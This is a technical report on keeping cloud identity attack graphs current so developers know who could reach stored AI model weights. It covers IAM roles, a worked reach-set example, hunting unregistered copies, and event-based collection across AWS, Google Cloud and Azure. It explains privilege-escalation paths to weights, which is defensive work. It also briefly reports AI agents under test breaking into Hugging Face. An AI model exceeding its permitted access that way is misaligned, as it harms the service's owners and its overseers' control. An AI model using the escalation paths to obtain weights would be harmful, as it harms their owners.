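# Keeping identity attack graphs for AI model weight storage current as cloud infrastructure changes

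## Identity attack graphs and why they need rebuilding

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, saved in very large files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's knowledge or safeguards. Developers commonly keep these files in cloud storage, where permissions control which people and programs can read them. An identity attack graph is a map of these permissions. Its nodes are identities and resources, and each edge is an action that lets one node gain control of or access to another. A chain of edges that ends at the weights is a path by which someone could obtain them, whether or not anyone meant to create it.

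SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes how BloodHound, the security firm's graphing program, began in 2016 by covering only Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of the users and computers in a company network. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) presents a free collector that supplies BloodHound with data from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and credits half a dozen earlier tools for mapping cloud environments. All of these tools use the permissions in force when they run, but cloud permissions change throughout the day.

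### Principals, roles and policies

A cloud customer does everything by sending requests to the provider, such as requests to start a machine, read a file or delete a user. AWS's *How IAM works* describes each request as having a principal that makes it, an action and a resource to act on. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the AWS service that permits or refuses requests. A principal may be a user, a role or the service identity of a workload (a program that runs in the cloud). The most important resource here is the bucket, a container for files. Users, roles and buckets belong to an account, and a large company may have hundreds of accounts.

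A role is an identity with permissions but no single owner and no password. When an authorized person or program *assumes* a role, AWS issues temporary credentials, and the caller has the role's permissions instead of its own until the session ends, as AWS's *IAM roles* explains. The role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and the caller usually also needs a matching permission. One role can also assume another. AWS limits each of these chained sessions to an hour, but a caller can still move from one role to the other.

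Programs get their permissions in much the same way. The owner of a Lambda function, a piece of code that AWS runs on demand, gives it an execution role. According to AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*, Lambda assumes that role automatically whenever the function runs. Similarly, Google Cloud describes a service account attached to a resource as the identity of any job running there. In both clouds, whoever controls the code decides how its permissions are used.

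The permissions come from policies, which are short documents that allow or deny actions. An identity policy belongs to a user, group or role and lists what that identity may do, while a resource policy belongs to a bucket or other resource and lists who may do what to it. AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* gives an example, with invented users in one account, in which someone who read only the identity policies would be wrong about two users' access. Zhang has no identity policy but has full access to one resource because that resource's policy grants it. Carlos has an identity policy that allows him access to the same resource, but he can't use it because the resource's policy denies him, and a denial always overrides an allow.

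AWS lists nine types of policy, several of which can only take permissions away, such as the service control policies a company uses to limit all its accounts at once. An *effective permission* is what a principal can do after all applicable policies are taken into account. A well-made attack graph bases its edges on effective permissions, because an attacker can't use a permission that another policy blocks.

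If a bucket is encrypted with the customer's own key, a principal needs permission to decrypt with that key as well as permission to read the files. SpecterOps warns that AWS decides the two by different rules, so having one permission doesn't reliably show whether a principal has the other. This report therefore defines a *weight store*, the target of the analysis, as any storage location that holds a usable copy of the weights, together with the key needed to read it.

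### Who may read, and who can come to read

Cloud providers can already list who may read a given bucket, and a weight store ought to have such a list. In June 2025 AWS added a feature to its IAM Access Analyzer that checks daily which users and roles inside an organisation have access to the resources a security team has chosen. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the analysis combines identity policies, resource policies and organisation-wide limits, and works for organisations of up to 70,000 principals.

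A principal without permission to read the weights bucket may still be able to become, or control, one that has it. In the simplest case, a role can read the bucket, so anyone who can assume the role can read it too, even if the bucket doesn't appear in their own policies. Similarly, anyone who can change the code in a workload can use the workload's permissions, because the new code runs with them. Someone who can edit a role's trust policy, or issue a new access key for another user, can also obtain access that no policy yet gives them.

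SpecterOps calls the shorter list an access graph and the longer one an attack graph. It argues that auditors tend to stop at the access graph because they judge each right by its intended use. Its consultants report client networks where every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because staff never used those rights. SpecterOps sells attack graph software, so it may overstate how badly access reviews perform. But the difference between the two lists follows from what a role is and doesn't depend on survey evidence.

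The longer list also takes more computation to produce, and a customer can get the shorter one without realising it. Google Cloud has a command that lists which identities have access to a resource, with an option to include access gained by impersonating a service account. The option is off by default, and the documentation calls it a "very expensive operation" because it triggers many derived queries.

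The longer list has a name here, the *reach set*: all principals with at least one path in the graph to a weight store. If $P$ is the set of principals and $W$ the set of weight stores, then

$$R = \{\,p \in P : \text{the graph has a path from } p \text{ to some } w \in W\,\}$$

Everyone who may read a weight store directly is in $R$, one edge away from the store. Who else is in $R$ depends on which edges count as steps. SpecterOps defines 156 kinds of edge for AWS, but its path search follows only 36 of them. For example, AWSHound records an edge when a role's trust policy names a user, but the search does not follow that edge. It follows a separate edge, which AWSHound adds only when the user's own permissions also allow them to assume the role.

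### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer keeps its weights in one bucket, in one account. A training role can read the bucket and use its key, and 5 researchers can assume that role. The same account has a deployment role, which 40 engineers (none of them among the 5 researchers) can assume to release software. The account also has an export job, a program that packages finished models. The job runs as its own export role, which cannot yet read the bucket.

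At the start, only the training role may read the weights directly. Five researchers can assume that role, so the reach set has 6 principals: the role and the five researchers. It excludes the engineers and the deployment role because they have no path to the bucket.

Two teams each propose a change. Change A lets the export role read the bucket and use the bucket's key, which the export job needs. On its own, this change adds one edge, from the export role to the bucket. Nobody can assume the export role or alter the job that runs as it, so only the role itself joins the reach set, which then has 7 members.

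Change B lets the deployment role replace the export job's code so that engineers can ship fixes to it. On its own, this change gives 41 principals (the deployment role and the 40 engineers who can use it) control of the export role. But the export role cannot read the weights, so the reach set stays at 6.

With both changes in place there is an unbroken path: an engineer assumes the deployment role, the deployment role can replace the job's code, the job runs as the export role, and the export role can read the bucket. To the original 6 the count adds 1 for the export role, 1 for the deployment role and 40 for the engineers, which makes 48. (The export job is a resource on the path and not a principal, so it adds nothing.)

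| State of the account | Principals that may read the weights directly | Reach set |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 1 | 6 |
| Change A only | 2 | 7 |
| Change B only | 1 | 6 |
| Changes A and B | 2 | 48 |

The second and fourth rows have the same list of direct readers. A reviewer who watched only that list would see one new reader, with an obvious reason to be there, while the number of principals that could obtain the weights rose from 6 to 48. A alone adds 1 principal and B alone adds 0, but together they add 42.

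Nothing in the example is unusual. Deployment roles are meant to replace code, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* warns that a pipeline could become a "confused deputy", a program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Google has had to close a related gap in its own products. Someone who wants to run code under a service account normally needs the Service Account User role, which Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes, but some services used to skip that check. Users of App Engine, a service for hosting applications, could deploy code that ran as its default service account without permission to impersonate that account, which automatically received the broad Editor role. Google Cloud acknowledges that this may have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". It now requires the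 check, but the old behaviour persists in some organisations that depended on it.

Real chains can be longer. To demonstrate AWSHound, SpecterOps built an example company in which a user whose only permission was to update development functions had a path through staging and production to the account that manages the whole organisation. SpecterOps planted the path, so it isn't evidence of how common such paths are, but the firm says its consultants have seen each step in clients' environments, and that each looked like reasonable scoping on its own.

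### What alters the graph from day to day

The example also explains why a correct graph becomes wrong. Suppose a security team drew its graph before change B and has not redrawn it. When somebody proposes change A, the old graph shows a reach set of 7 and the team approves, but the true figure is 48. The same few lines of policy can affect the reach set differently depending on everything else in the account at that moment. A graph's *staleness* is the time by which it lags behind the live environment.

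Most events that alter a graph are routine. Deployments are the obvious example, since a release often adds new permissions along with new code, and could add either A or B.

New workloads bring new roles, and increasingly these are created automatically. On 12 August 2026 AWS (2026) released role manager, which creates the roles a service needs when a customer sets it up. It is on by default in accounts created through AWS's new sign-up experience. When a developer creates a Lambda function with role manager enabled, AWS cannot know which services the code will call, so it attaches a role with a policy called PowerUserAccess, which covers AWS services generally but not identity management. AWS recommends disabling role manager for production workloads and narrowing its roles before they go live. In an account that held weights, a new function like this could add its role, and everyone able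 to change its code, to the reach set as soon as it was created, unless the bucket, the key or an organisation-wide limit blocked access. AWS also adds its own roles for services that a customer already uses, and may announce them by email.

Staff changes also affect the reach set. If members of a group can assume the training role, each person who joins the group adds one to the set. Sometimes a new principal doesn't even need to join a group. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that a trust policy naming a whole account can in practice cover every principal in it, including those created after the policy was written. The reach set can then grow without any change to the policies near the weights.

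Emergency fixes are harder to track. An engineer repairing a failed job at night may give its role far more access than it needs and forget to remove it. AWS suggests keeping emergency users for times when a company's normal sign-in system is down, and the graph should include those users too. Manual repairs also cause drift, a difference between the live environment and the code that is supposed to define it.

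Paths also disappear as people leave and teams delete roles, and investigators using a stale graph then pursue paths that no longer exist. SpecterOps says changes happen "thousands of times a day" in a mature organisation, but offers no measurement. It does report the size of one graph. An AWSHound run over more than 500 accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges, too many to keep up to date by hand.

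A pipeline keeps the graph up to date. It starts with an inventory of the weight stores, because the attack paths end there. A collector then reads the identities and policies of every account on a schedule, and each full round produces a *snapshot*. Between snapshots, the provider sends *change events*, which record that somebody altered a resource or policy. An evaluator uses the snapshots and events to work out effective permissions and draw the edges. A backward search from the weight stores then gives the reach set, preferably by recomputing only the part of the graph that a change affects. Many companies declare their cloud resources in files, a practice called *infrastructure-as-code*, and the tool that applies those files first produces a *plan* of the changes it would make. The pipeline can therefore test a change before deployment, using *policy-as-code checks* that pass or block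 it under written rules and a trial run of the plan against the current graph. After deployment, the pipeline compares the live environment with the declared one to find drift, looks for paths that were absent from the previous graph, and reports both to the people who can fix them.

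## Keeping track of where the weights are stored

The search for attack paths works backwards from a list of weight stores, so it can't find a path to a store that isn't on the list. The list goes out of date as easily as the rest of the graph, because AI developers make new copies of their weights all the time and each copy has its own permissions.

### How copies multiply

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the training job regularly saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't lose the work. A 60-day run that saves every six hours writes 240 checkpoints. The early ones are of little use to a thief, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. If the bucket has replication turned on, the storage service also copies each new file to a second bucket, which has its own policy and often its own key.

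Once the model is finished, testers take a copy to evaluate, sometimes into a separate account. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) produces a new set of weights, which may be as sensitive as the original. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of adjustments, which is useless without the original model and so isn't a weight store on its own. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, often keep the weights on local disks, and someone who controls such a server can read them without permission on the bucket. A snapshot of one of these disks (a backup, unrelated to the identity snapshots that the collector makes) also contains the weights, and restoring it requires a separate permission.

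*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is to find a copy with weaker protection than the main one. Some of these copies are made deliberately, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't secured them. Others are accidental, such as leftover checkpoints or a researcher's temporary copy. RAND's real cases come from outside AI. Uber, for instance, kept backups of user data in a less secure environment, and attackers accessed them there.

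### What a missing copy does to the count

Before change A or change B, the developer in the earlier example has a reach set of 6 identities. A researcher copies the latest checkpoint to an evaluation bucket in another account and doesn't register it. An evaluation role can read that bucket, and 20 testers, all new to the example, can assume the role. The true reach set is now 27 (the original 6, the evaluation role and the 20 testers), but the pipeline still reports 6.

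The pipeline would also report 6 if the copy were in a bucket that the deployment role could read. The true figure would then be 47, which is the original 6 plus the deployment role and its 40 engineers. If only the training role could read the copy, 6 would be correct by chance.

Collecting permissions more often doesn't help. The graph may already contain the evaluation bucket, the role and all 20 testers, with every edge correct, but nothing marks the bucket as a target. If $R(W)$ is the reach set for a list of weight stores $W$, then

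$$R(W) = \bigcup_{w \in W} R(\{w\})$$

because a principal counts if it can reach any store on the list. Leaving a store off can therefore make the reported reach set too small but never too large. The opposite mistake, keeping a store on the list after someone has deleted its files, wastes investigators' time but doesn't hide a path.

### Ways to find copies, and how each fails

A program that writes weights can also register them. The training job sends a central registry the location, size and encryption key of each checkpoint, along with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that helps identify identical copies. This works well for checkpoints, but it covers only programs written to use the registry. It misses copies that researchers make by hand, and replicas and backups that the cloud provider makes after the job finishes. Restricting who may write to the official buckets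 doesn't solve this, because anyone who can read the weights can write them to another bucket.

A broader measure is to require tags, which are labels on cloud resources. A company can have the cloud refuse to create a bucket or disk without one. This doesn't ensure that the tag is accurate, because people choose it while the bucket is still empty, and a bucket tagged for evaluation data keeps that tag after someone saves a checkpoint there. Buckets older than the rule may have no tag, and a disk snapshot doesn't always inherit its disk's tag.

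Searching storage doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. Storage services can list files with their sizes, and weights are large. A model with 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Developers usually split weights into many files, so the search should filter by the total size of each folder. If this model were split into 5-gigabyte files, there would be 400 of them, and a filter for single files over 100 gigabytes would miss them all. The filter should also allow for compressed versions, since RAND points out that models still perform decently at 4 bits per parameter, which would shrink this one to half a terabyte.

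Filtering by file format (many weight files end in ".safetensors") misses files that have been renamed or packed into an archive. Filtering by size also raises false alarms over training data. Neither filter finds files inside disks or snapshots, because a bucket inventory doesn't cover them. AWS produces its inventories daily or weekly, so they can miss a copy that is created and deleted between two of them. The collector also may not have permission to list every bucket.

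Access logs show who read a file and when. If an unfamiliar role reads the whole model, there may be a new copy somewhere, but the log doesn't show what the reader did with the data. Cloud providers often leave logging of individual file reads off by default, and customers who turn it on have to pay for the large volume of records. Logs are also a poor way to find forgotten checkpoints, because a checkpoint that nobody reads generates no read records.

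These methods fail in different ways, so it helps to compare their results. A cautious pipeline would treat any unregistered collection of files large enough to be a model as a weight store until someone had checked it, which would cause some false alarms. Under this rule, the reported reach set in the example would grow from 6 to 27 after the next inventory of the evaluation bucket.

### Why the key is part of the target

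Cloud storage normally encrypts files, but this doesn't always add a barrier. With a provider's default encryption, the storage service decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. Reading a file requires a separate permission to decrypt only if the customer uses their own key. In that case, the graph should draw an edge to the weight store only from principals that have both permissions.

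Leaving the key out would hide changes in who can reach the weights. Suppose a backup role in the example can read every bucket in the account but can't use the weights key, so it is outside the reach set. If someone edits the key's policy to let the role decrypt, the role joins the reach set, along with everyone who can assume it. A pipeline that monitored only the bucket's policy and the role's own policy would miss this, because neither has changed. A principal that can read the files and edit the key's policy already belongs in the reach set, because it can give itself permission to decrypt.

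Each copy needs its own record of which key encrypts it. When someone copies an encrypted file through the storage service, the service decrypts it and encrypts the new copy with whatever key the destination uses. A checkpoint encrypted with a closely guarded key can so end up in a bucket that uses default encryption, where anyone with access to the bucket can read it. If the copies share a key, the provider's record of its use can help find them, and destroying the key makes all of them unreadable, including any that nobody has found.

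Keys can also end up in forgotten backups. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained keys and passwords. RAND recommends holding all keys for weights in a key management system so that none are stored in plain text. Its later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends encrypting weights while they are being generated as well as in storage.

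### RAND's recommendations and what followed

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and set out five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL2, weights stay on servers and off laptops, and the organisation either prevents copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. RAND calls centralising the copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees can't make another copy of the full weights without approval from several people, including a senior executive.

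SL3 also limits how many people have access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access. These numbers are expert judgements. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, give full access to the weights and so don't meet its SL3 rules.

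Limiting the number of authorised people doesn't limit the reach set. The developer in the example authorises five researchers, well under all of RAND's limits. But after changes A and B, 45 people (the researchers and the 40 engineers) can obtain the weights and therefore copy them, more than twice RAND's limit of 20 people who may make copies.

Governments have since asked developers to keep lists of their own. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks for a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections, and for proportionate protection of confidential weights, according to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. It calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations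 where a model's parameters are stored, and for protection of weights in temporary storage, according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* by ASIS, an association of security professionals. An attack graph needs such a registry as its list of targets, but the registry will be only as complete as the search for copies used to build it. The European Commission says the EU code's security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

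Researchers have also repeatedly considered keeping fewer copies of model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few data centres, which would make it easier to monitor all use of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests using hardware that would itself enforce the protection of weights. A later RAND report describes weights as easier to centralise than research insights, which spread through documents and conversations.

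### What AI developers say about access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers publicly commit to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that promises security measures based on RAND's, including strict access controls, but only once its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The reviewers gave the developer 0% for quantitative security thresholds.

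Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that training a large language model involves many teams, so many people have access to the weights. The first line of defence it describes is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team continuously monitors who has access to which parts of the model infrastructure and how they use that access, and looks for access to remove. To catch a case like the 40 engineers in the example, such a team would have to review indirect paths as well as the permissions people hold.

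Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If every route to the weights requires a second person's approval, the graph should show that one compromised account is no longer enough to reach them. The limit on outgoing data slows theft but does not change the reach set. Anthropic said in its accompanying report that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

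In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It tightened access in 2026 after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* said the company was "further controlling access to model weights" across its research infrastructure.

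Later that year, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain the weights, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. That reply doesn't establish who can change code that runs with permission to read the weights elsewhere. In the running example, the engineers get to the weights by changing such code.

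No AI developer appears to have published an attack graph of access to its weights, a count of the principals that could reach them, or how often it updates either. Developers have good reason to keep the graph secret, since it would show attackers how to reach the weights. Publishing the count and update frequency would reveal much less, and without them outsiders can't tell how many principals could reach a developer's weights or whether that number is growing.

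## Collecting identity state by schedule and by change event

Once the pipeline has a list of weight stores, it needs the current permissions of every principal that might reach them. The collector gets these from the cloud provider, either by reading everything on a schedule or by waiting for change notices. Full reads are slow and notices sometimes go missing, so a reliable pipeline uses both methods.

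### Reading everything on a schedule

A full scan of AWS starts in the account that manages the organisation, which can list all the others. In each account, the collector then assumes a role that can read permissions but can't change them. It lists the users, groups and roles and reads their policies, including each role's trust policy. It gets the policies on buckets and encryption keys from other services, because IAM doesn't hold them. In the running example, it would also have to look up the export job's role in Lambda, or whichever service runs the job.

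AWS returns long lists in pages. Each page except the last comes with a marker, which the collector sends back to get the next page. A collector that stops too early writes a snapshot that looks complete but omits some principals. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per second. A collector that exceeds the limit gets an error and should wait longer before each retry. Scanning more often can therefore backfire. Veza, which sells software that maps access across a company's systems, warns in *Extraction and Discovery Intervals* that a shorter interval can make scans take longer overall.

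At the end, the collector writes everything it found as a snapshot. It should record when it read each object and which reads failed, so that an account where every request failed doesn't look like an account with no roles.

The list of accounts needs refreshing too. Veza does this in a separate job called discovery, which looks for new data sources, while extraction reads the permissions in the sources it already knows. Until discovery finds a new account, the graph omits it however often extraction runs. Veza's default interval for AWS and most other systems is one hour, measured from the end of one run to the start of the next, so if a run takes three hours, a new one starts about every four. Customers can also set fixed times, but Veza skips any run that comes due while the previous one is still going and doesn't make it up later.

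### How a long scan mixes different moments

Permissions keep changing while a scan runs. The snapshot records each object as it was when the collector reached it, so the snapshot as a whole may describe a state that never existed.

Suppose a scan begins while change A is in force. Change A lets the export role read the weights. At 03:00 the team withdraws it and makes change B, which lets the deployment role replace the export job's code, so the two changes are never in force together. But the collector checks the export role at 02:30, when that role can still read the weights, and the deployment role at 03:30, when that role can already replace the code. The snapshot therefore shows a path for all 40 engineers and a reach set of 48, although the true figure was 7 before 03:00 and 6 afterwards.

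A snapshot can also understate the reach set, which is more dangerous. Suppose both changes are in force all night, so the true reach set is 48. At 03:00 the team moves the export job to a new role with the same permissions and deletes the old one. The collector listed the account's roles at 02:30, before the new role existed, and reaches the old role's policies at 03:30, after that role was deleted. The snapshot therefore contains neither role and gives a reach set of 6.

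A collector can catch some of these errors by looking for references to objects that are missing from the snapshot. In the second case, the export job would reference a role that isn't there. Scanning accounts in parallel also helps, because it shortens the time in which things can change. A more reliable fix is to start recording change events before the scan begins, then re-read every object that changed during the scan.

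Some providers keep their own inventory, which saves the collector many requests. AWS Config can deliver a snapshot of all the resources it records in an account. Google Cloud's equivalent, Cloud Asset Inventory, can also show the state of resources and policies at times up to 35 days in the past. But the provider has to assemble these inventories too, and Google Cloud promises only "eventual consistency" for current data and best-effort consistency for the history.

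### Following changes in AWS

Change B shows how event-driven collection works. A team member sends IAM a request to add a permission to the deployment role. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs such requests, records it as an event and passes it to EventBridge, which sends events to other programs according to the customer's rules. One rule matches the event and puts it in a queue. The collector takes the event from the queue, reads the role's name, and fetches the role's current policies from IAM. It then replaces the old policies in the graph's data, and the later stages of the pipeline recalculate the reach set.

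Several settings can break this chain without causing an error. AWS explains that CloudTrail events reach rules like this one only if the customer has set up a trail, a configuration that keeps the log. According to an AWS help page, *Why doesn't my EventBridge rule work in Regions other than the one...*, a rule only matches events in its own region, and IAM sends its events only to the us-east-1 region, in Virginia. A company that runs everything in Frankfurt and puts its rule there would miss changes to roles. It would need a rule in us-east-1 to catch them, as well as rules in Frankfurt for its buckets and keys. Each account also has its own events, so a large company needs rules that forward them all to one place.

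A rule can also be too narrow. AWS's *How do I monitor IAM events and set up event notifications* gives a sample rule that matches requests to create or delete policies. That may be enough for an alert, but it misses other changes that can enlarge the reach set, such as adding a user to a group. It is safer to match every IAM event, which AWS allows, and let the collector discard what it doesn't need. Further rules should cover changes to bucket policies, key policies and the roles that workloads run as. By default, EventBridge rules ignore read-only requests, so the collector's own reads don't trigger more reads.

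AWS Config collects resource configurations both after changes and periodically. When a resource changes, Config re-reads it and any related resources, then sends a notification with the new configuration. In AWS's example, when someone removes a firewall rule, Config re-reads the group of rules and every machine that uses that group. The periodic checks catch changes that didn't come from a customer's request. AWS suggests using the notifications to update outside systems that need to reflect a customer's configuration, which would include an attack graph.

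The notifications include old and new values. In an example from the AWS help page *How do I understand the configurationItemDiff field*, someone attaches a policy to a role, and the notification identifies the role and shows the policy's attachment count rising from 2 to 3.

AWS Config can record continuously or daily. Daily recording keeps only the latest state from each 24 hours, so a permission granted at 10:00 and removed at 16:00 might leave no record. Customers can also choose where Config records IAM. AWS recommends recording users, groups, roles and customer-written policies in a single region, to avoid duplicates and rate limits. But Config can't record them in any region it has added since February 2022, such as Zurich or Spain, so a company that turned it on only there would have no IAM history.

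### Google Cloud's feeds

In Google Cloud, a customer creates a feed for a project, a folder or the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Monitor asset changes with Pub/Sub* explains that the feed sends a message with the new and prior states whenever a resource or policy it covers changes. By default, the message gives only basic facts, such as a bucket's name and when it last changed, but the customer can request policy details too. With those details, if the weights were in Google Cloud and the team made change A by editing the bucket's policy, the message could include the policy before and after the edit, so the collector could see who had gained access without another query.

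The prior state also helps the collector detect lost messages. If it doesn't match what the graph holds, the collector has missed a change or received the messages out of order, and it should read the bucket again. This check only detects a lost message when a later one arrives about the same object. If nobody changes the bucket's policy again, the graph stays wrong until the next full scan. Google says its inventory can miss updates, but rarely does.

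A new feed can take up to 10 minutes to start working. The collector should create the feed, wait for it to start, and then take its first snapshot, or it may miss changes made after the snapshot but before the feed is working. A feed also stops for good once Google permanently deletes the project in which the customer created it, so the customer shouldn't create it in a project that someone might delete during a cleanup.

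### Microsoft's logs and delta queries

Microsoft splits identity between two systems. Entra ID is its directory of users, groups and applications. Azure, its cloud, holds the role assignments that give those users and groups access to storage and other resources. Azure's activity log records changes to role assignments, and Entra has its own audit log. A collector that followed only Azure's log would detect a group gaining access to the weights but miss new people joining the group.

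For Entra, Microsoft also offers a delta query, which returns only what has changed since the collector's last query. The collector first pages through all the objects it tracks, then receives a link containing a token that marks its place. When it uses the link later, it gets the changed objects and a new link. Delta queries cover users, applications and the roles that people hold in those applications, among other things.

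If the collector is down for a day, its next delta query still returns that day's changes. But tokens for directory objects last at most seven days. After that, as Biret (2020) explained on Microsoft's developer blog, the query fails and the collector has to read everything again. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Graph Delta Queries with Entra ID Groups* (2026) points out that this limit makes delta queries unsuitable for reporting how groups have changed over the past 30 days. They do suit a collector, which keeps a local copy of the directory up to date.

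If the first request lists particular properties, Microsoft also limits tracking to those, and later requests can't change the list. A collector that requested the names of groups but not their members would detect renamed groups but miss new members. This fault would be hard to spot because the queries would appear to work.

Connell, a developer who writes about Microsoft's tools, describes how Microsoft can also notify a program when a user or group changes. A collector can run its delta query as soon as it receives the notification. If a notification is lost, the next scheduled query picks up the change.

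### Reading the object again or replaying the event

When a change event arrives, the collector can either read the changed object again from the provider or replay the event, which means applying the change it describes directly to the graph. Replaying saves a request to the provider, but it works only if every event arrives complete and in order, which none of the providers' feeds guarantees. It also requires the collector to know the exact effect of every type of request, including types the provider adds later, while reading the object again requires only the object's name.

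The easiest problem to see is that events can arrive out of order. Suppose someone detaches a policy from a role and attaches it again ten seconds later, but the two events arrive in reverse. A collector that replays them would add a policy the graph already has and then remove it, leaving the graph without a permission that the role holds. A collector that re-reads the role after each event would find the policy attached. Events can easily arrive out of order in AWS, because EventBridge doesn't guarantee order and AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that CloudTrail's log files don't list events in any specific order.

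Duplicate events cause similar problems. AWS says that events sent to EventBridge with "durable" delivery arrive at least once, so they may arrive twice, while events sent with "best effort" delivery may, in rare cases, never arrive. One action can also produce several events. Starting a machine, for example, produces one from CloudTrail and others from the service that runs the machine. If a second copy of an "attach" event arrives after someone has detached the policy, replaying it puts the permission back in the graph. CloudTrail gives each event a unique ID, so the collector can discard exact copies, but the ID doesn't help when two services report the same action separately. If the collector re-reads the current state instead of replaying events, a duplicate only causes an extra request.

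Lost events are harder to deal with. IAM sends events to EventBridge on a best-effort basis. EventBridge retries failed deliveries and can move events that keep failing to a separate queue, but if an event never reaches EventBridge, the collector has no sign that anything changed. Re-reading limits the damage, because the next event about the same role makes the collector fetch the role's full current state, including the result of the missed change. With replay, the error would stay in the graph until a full scan.

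AWS's *Quotas in Amazon CloudTrail* says CloudTrail doesn't send EventBridge any event over 256 KB. EventBridge raised its own limit to 1 MB in January 2026, according to AWS's *Announcing increased 1 MB payload size support in Amazon EventBridge* (2026), but that doesn't help with events CloudTrail never sends. Smaller events can arrive incomplete. In a question on AWS's help forum, *CloudTrail event too large*, a customer describes an event about new machines in which a short note had replaced the details because they came to 109,435 bytes, which left nothing to replay. IAM policies are only a few kilobytes long, so this mostly affects events from other services. Config also has a size limit, but it sends a summary of an oversized notification and puts the full version in a bucket.

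Re-reading an IAM object soon after a change can still return the old policy, because changes take time to spread across AWS's servers, so the collector should read the object again a few minutes later. If two copies of the collector read the same role at nearly the same time, the slower one could also overwrite a newer result with an older one. To prevent this, each result should carry the time of the read, and the graph should reject any result older than the one it already holds.

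A re-read also shows only the state at that moment. The collector may miss a permission that lasted less than a minute, even though someone could have used it. The pipeline should keep the events as well, so that investigators can see such permissions.

### Combining schedules and events

AWS IAM Access Analyzer combines the two methods when it looks for access from outside the organisation. It analyses a resource again when someone changes the resource's policy, and it periodically analyses all resource policies. If CloudTrail fails to deliver a change event, Access Analyzer detects the change in the next periodic scan, which AWS says happens within 24 hours. Changes to resource control policies, which limit access to resources across a whole organisation, never trigger a new analysis, so Access Analyzer accounts for them only in the periodic scan.

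Veza uses logs in two ways, which it says people often confuse. The first is incremental extraction, which changes what a run collects. Veza uses it for Okta, a service companies use to manage staff sign-ins, where a full extraction can take several hours. Each run starts at its usual time, reads Okta's log, and collects only new and changed data, which it adds to the results of an earlier full extraction. If the log shows no changes, the run finishes without sending any requests to Okta's main interface. Veza goes back to a full extraction if log collection is off or too far behind, if there is no earlier full extraction, or if someone has changed the integration's settings.

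The second is audit log scheduling, which Veza uses for SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document-sharing service. When the log shows certain kinds of activity, Veza marks the source as out of date, and the next scheduled run reads the whole source. Otherwise, Veza skips the run. Logged activity never starts a run early, so a change still waits for the next scheduled time, by default up to a day away.

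This second method depends on which events mark a source as out of date. Opening or downloading a file does, so Veza rarely skips a busy site. Most sharing-link events don't, even though a sharing link can give someone access to a document. On a quiet site, a new link could be missing from the graph until other activity triggers a run or the weekly full extraction happens.

That weekly extraction safeguards both methods. By default, Veza reads everything at least every seven days, whatever the logs show. A change missing from the log could therefore go unseen for up to a week, which is a long time if it opens a path to model weights. The developer could run full extractions of its sign-in service more often, but each one adds load and takes longer.

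For AWS, Veza uses neither method and reads everything on each run. But the sign-in service still matters to a developer who stores weights in AWS. If members of an Okta group can assume the deployment role, adding someone to that group can enlarge the reach set without any change in AWS.

### Daily collection and objects that disappear

SpecterOps gives more relaxed advice for BloodHound Enterprise, the paid version of its graphing program. It says daily collection is "usually sufficient" for Active Directory and Azure because objects there typically change slowly. It recommends collecting sessions, the records of who is logged in to which computer, more often, and suggests every seven hours. Because seven doesn't divide evenly into 24, the collection times shift from day to day and catch people who work different hours.

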